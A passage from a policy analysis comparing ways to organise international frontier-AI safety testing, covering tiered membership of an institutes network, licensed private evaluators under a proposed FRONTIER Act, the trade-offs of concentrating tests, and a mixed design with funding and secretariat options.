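Tiers would also let the Network work with China without making it a full member. China could join as an associate, or particular Chinese institutions could join projects as observers. Any problems with a project would last only as long as the project itself. AI companies could be observers too, but Adan, Guest and Araujo would keep them out of groups that set the Network's priorities.

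The tiers would not give every member early access to models. The three researchers advised against arranging early access through the Network because the information was too sensitive and companies might prefer to choose their testers. They also thought companies cooperated with the American and British institutes partly because those governments could pressure them, and the Network could not.

#### Accredited private evaluators

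Governments could also license private organisations to test models and agree to accept their results. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes that a neutral body set standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of control, and that authorised auditors certify models against them, including Chinese open-weight models. The United States could enforce the scheme by requiring download sites to check that a foreign model is certified before hosting it. Sites outside American jurisdiction could still offer uncertified models, so this would work better on companies than on determined criminals.

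### The case for concentration

The shortage of experts is a good reason to have fewer testing bodies. A small institute might never be able to build a test like UK AISI's Zero Energy network. A strong team can also get better results from the access it has. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, UK AISI tested GPT-5 before its release and found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all.

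But merging institutes would not necessarily merge their staff. If Singapore stopped testing, its evaluators might join a local company rather than move to London. Testing for different risks also requires different skills. CEPA notes that METR specialises in testing whether models can replicate on their own, while Apollo Research studies deception. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up UK AISI, told CEPA he doubted any single outside evaluator could set global standards. The shortage is therefore a better argument for a few strong teams in each field than for one team covering everything.

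Fewer testers would also make it easier to protect unreleased models. If, for illustration, each tester independently had a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, the annual chance of at least one leak would be about 2% with two testers and nearly 10% with ten.

The usual reply is that the kind of access matters as much as the number of testers. A leaked copy of the weights would be disastrous, while a leaked password for a public-facing version might do little harm. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), which drew on discussions with 39 experts, sets out the risks of different kinds of access in a matrix. Developers could use such a matrix to give many institutes limited access and reserve the deepest access for a few. This would weaken the security case for concentrating testing, but only for tests that work with limited access.

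Concentration should also make results easier to compare, because two bodies may agree on a token limit or scoring rule much faster than ten would. However, institutes can get much of this benefit by sharing their settings and logs, as the Network's pilot showed. They would not all have to run the same test.

#### Sixty agreements or twelve

Concentrating testing would also save developers work. CEPA warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests if every government develops its own standards. If six developers each needed an access agreement with each of ten institutes, they would have to sign 60 agreements, each covering confidentiality, safeguards and publication. With two institutes, they would have to sign 12.

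This overstates the saving if the other eight institutes want the results. If each signed a sharing agreement with both testers, that would add 16 agreements (8 × 2), bringing the total to 28. Developers would still deal with two testers instead of ten, but governments would take on some of the paperwork. Adan, Guest and Araujo also warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know it will share the results widely.

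Mutual recognition could save work without closing any institutes. *Safer together*, an essay by the AI policy research group The Future Society, suggests that when one member of the Network tests a model, all the others could accept the result. Ten institutes could then divide the models among themselves instead of each testing every one. But given the pilot's scoring faults, the tester would probably have to share its methods as well as its result.

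#### A clear counterpart

A government with one main testing body is easier for foreigners to deal with, which is part of the Asia Society's case for consolidating testing in China. But a government could keep several testing laboratories and get much of this benefit from a single contact office, if the office had the authority to make the laboratories answer questions.

### The case against concentration

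#### One decision can stop the testing

British testers temporarily lost access to some new American models in September 2026. A country that had given up its own testing would have had no alternative until access returned. A month earlier, CEPA's essay had quoted Bradley calling Britain's partnership with the US government "very robust", a reasonable judgment given what he knew. Changes of leadership can also disrupt a testing body, as happened at CAISSI.

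Supporters of concentration can reply that if the few designated bodies belong to different governments, one can carry on when another loses its director or its budget. This works only if no single decision can stop them all. An American order could cut off model access for testers in London, Tokyo and Brussels on the same day, and adding more foreign testers would do little to protect against that.

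A reserve tester would help with other failures. It would keep copies of the main tests, run them regularly on open-weight models, and take over if a designated body could not work. It could take over testing of closed models only if developers had agreed in advance to give it access. *Safer together* recommends that institutes specialise, but warns that relying too heavily on partners in critical areas could harm them if political tensions ended the cooperation.

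#### Two testers can miss the same danger

A second tester adds less protection if it works the same way as the first. Suppose each of two testers misses a particular danger 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). If they use the same method and always fail together, the second tester adds nothing, because both still miss the danger in 20% of cases.

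Real testers would probably fall somewhere in between. With the same miss rate *p* for both, and a correlation *ρ* between their errors, the chance that both miss the danger is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

Here that comes to 0.04 + 0.16*ρ*. A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%.

If the two teams merge, and better staff and equipment reduce the miss rate to 10%, the merged team does better than the two separate teams only if the correlation between their misses was above 0.375. The case for merging depends on how much better a larger team would be and how differently the separate teams work. Nobody seems to have measured either for frontier testing.

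More testers also produce more false alarms. If two testers each wrongly flag 10% of safe models, and their errors are independent, together they will wrongly flag 19%. A government that delayed a release whenever either tester objected would catch more dangerous models but also delay more safe ones. It could instead call for further tests when the testers disagree.

Institutes can best limit shared blind spots by standardising their reports but not their tests. For example, they could state their token limits and scoring rules in the same format, while one used a simulated office network and another used real software with known flaws. Shared testing software is harder to avoid. British and Chinese testers have both used Inspect, so a fault in it could affect results in both countries, although with more users, more people might notice the fault.

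#### Countries without a tester depend on others

A designated body will probably pay most attention to its own government's concerns. American testers may have little reason to check whether a model helps with a scam common in Nairobi. Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the Network's joint tests, but Singapore ran them.

Adan and colleagues (2026) also examined twelve African evaluation projects. African teams designed some of these but relied on outsiders for computing or model access. The makers of Uhura, a benchmark in African languages, tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. None of the twelve had a permanent evaluation team with its own computers and several years of secure funding.

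In the study, teams that designed a test had at most partial independence unless they also controlled the means of running it. This supports only limited conclusions, because the sample was small and the study's definition of independence includes being able to run and repeat tests.

Supporters of concentration could reply that a small country gets more from a good foreign test than from a weak domestic one. This is a fair point about hacking or biological weapons, where good tests are expensive and local differences usually matter less, but it is much less convincing for languages and local crime. Local tests can also be cheap. A speech recognition study by Sunbird AI in Uganda needed about 20 hours of computing on advanced chips, and a South African team used mostly its own hardware and volunteers to study how well models detect sentiment. Neither project tested for severe risks, but similar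 resources might be enough to check a model's safeguards in one language.

### How private accreditation would work

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from July, contains the fullest American plan for licensing private evaluators. These evaluators, called independent verification organisations, would assess developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would examine how well a company manages catastrophic risk, including its monitoring and governance, so their work would go beyond testing models.

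To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department. The plan would describe the organisation's tests, its staff's qualifications, how it would keep its methods current, and how it would check that companies fixed the problems it found. The under secretary would have to be satisfied that the organisation was independent of the AI industry. Expert panels could advise on the decision.

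The under secretary would have to revoke the licence if the organisation departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. The organisation could also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to control catastrophic risks adequately, unless it could show that it had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix, and that the failure happened because the developer ignored this advice.

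This gives an evaluator a good reason to report bad news. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless evaluator might keep its licence for years before a failure exposed it. Regular tests with planted faults, like the OPCW's, would reveal poor work sooner.

Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that it licenses competing organisations and lets them improve their methods instead of fixing one test in law. Competing evaluators could be less likely to share blind spots, but if developers choose their evaluators, competition could also reward the most lenient one. A licensing office could prevent this by assigning evaluators itself. It could also collect the fees and pay the evaluators, so that none would lose its next contract over an unwelcome finding.

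The evaluator must also be able to report results without the developer's consent. Under the arrangement in Scale AI's *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*, the American institute would help create tests, Scale would run them, and developers would choose whether to share the results with the institute. Scale argues that this spares governments the cost of building their own testing facilities. But a developer could keep a worrying result private, so the scheme would suit ordinary product testing better than testing for severe risks.

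Demand for private evaluators may soon exceed supply. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. It also describes three bills in Congress, including a revised FRONTIER Act, that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. If developers hire auditors before the government has a way to license them, the early contracts may set the standard for auditing.

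#### Acceptance in other countries

A foreign government might accept a private evaluator's measurements but not its verdict. The July bill treats catastrophic risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A government that expected fewer of those benefits, or whose banks had weaker defences, could reasonably draw a different conclusion from the same test. An agreement to recognise results should therefore cover how the evaluator ran the test and what it measured, and leave each government to decide what to do.

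For this to work, reports would need enough detail. OpenAI recommends that evaluators disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources were available, how they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how they checked the results. The company also helped found the Appia Foundation, which is meant to turn international standards into practical criteria so that evidence from one assessment is easier to use elsewhere. Appia could save time, but governments should be cautious about criteria written with the help of the companies that have to meet them.

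### Combining a few early testers with many checkers

It makes most sense to concentrate dangerous tests on unreleased models in a few bodies. Testing in different languages, assessing local risks and checking methods benefit from more participants, so a mixed design could share those tasks more widely.

Suppose an American developer has a model almost ready for release. CAISI and UK AISI use the developer's servers to test whether a version with its safeguards off can help with hacking and biological misuse. At the same time, eight other institutes receive the version customers will use, with its safeguards on. A Japanese team could check whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Japanese, and a Kenyan team could test it on local forms of fraud. A leak from these eight would matter much less because the developer is about to sell that version anyway.

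Some of the eight could also check the early testers' work, which Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) calls a confirmatory assessment. This may involve repeating a test, reviewing the method, or examining the assessment as a whole. Reviewers could find a faulty scoring rule from the records without having the dangerous version of the model, but they could not find an ability that nobody had tried to bring out, so the two early testers would still need to use different methods.

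With six developers, this design would require 12 detailed agreements for the early testers. If each developer also signed one standard agreement covering the other eight institutes, the total would be 18, far fewer than 60.

Adan and colleagues recommend conditions that would give the wider group real responsibility. Each institute should lead at least one area of testing, including its scoring, and have direct access to the model and to computing resources. It should also have written terms lasting several years, be free to publish separately, and keep the tests it helped build. A developer might accept most of these conditions for a version it was about to release, but would probably want to delay publication until release day.

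#### Funding, secretariat and sharing

The designs need different support. The table gives a minimum for each.

| Design | Funding | Secretariat | Rules on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international body | Regular payments from governments, large enough to compete for evaluators | A permanent staff with a mandate from member governments | Which governments receive a warning, and when |
| A few national bodies | National budgets, perhaps with payments from countries that use the results | A small office to coordinate tests | What other countries receive, with a deadline |
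| A wide network | A joint fund for members that lack staff or computers | A permanent office to organise projects and keep records | Methods for everyone and sensitive findings by tier |
| Private evaluators | Fees that developers cannot use to influence findings | A licensing office that can test evaluators and remove them | A common report format and a duty to report serious findings |
| Mixed design | National budgets for early testers and a joint fund for the others | A permanent office that keeps methods and arranges reviews | Full results for early testers and enough records for others to check the work |

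Adan, Guest and Araujo suggest that Network members might eventually pay according to a formula based on factors such as national income. Voluntary payments could come first, but a large donor could then stop a project by withdrawing. They also allow for company funding, with strict transparency. Companies could reasonably pay for computing time under such rules, but it would be safer if they had no say in which tests their money funded.

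In *Safer together*, Adan, Guest and Araujo compare three kinds of secretariat. One that rotates between countries would spread influence but might lose knowledge of earlier work and change priorities with each host. A permanent office in one country would keep its staff and records, though other members might suspect the host of favouring itself. An international organisation such as the OECD could offer legitimacy and an established way of sharing costs, but might be slow and pay less attention to frontier risks. They prefer a small mixed secretariat, with permanent American and British representatives and one to three rotating members.

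That arrangement would give the institutes likely to test models early control of the office that organises checks on their work. A mixed design would work better if the permanent office were in a country without early access, such as Canada or Japan, and the American and British institutes advised it.

The rules on sharing would be the hardest to agree on. Adan, Guest and Araujo see little risk in sharing testing software, definitions of incidents, and advice on which models to test and for what. They would share methods for national security tests only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. For the remaining results, the Network could borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, which they cite as a model for secure exchange between national agencies.

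Countries without early access would need a guaranteed minimum of information in return for relying on others. The early testers could promise to tell them within two days if a model crossed an agreed danger threshold, even if the details had to stay secret. They could also promise to report immediately if they lost access to a model, so that nobody mistook the absence of a warning for a good result.
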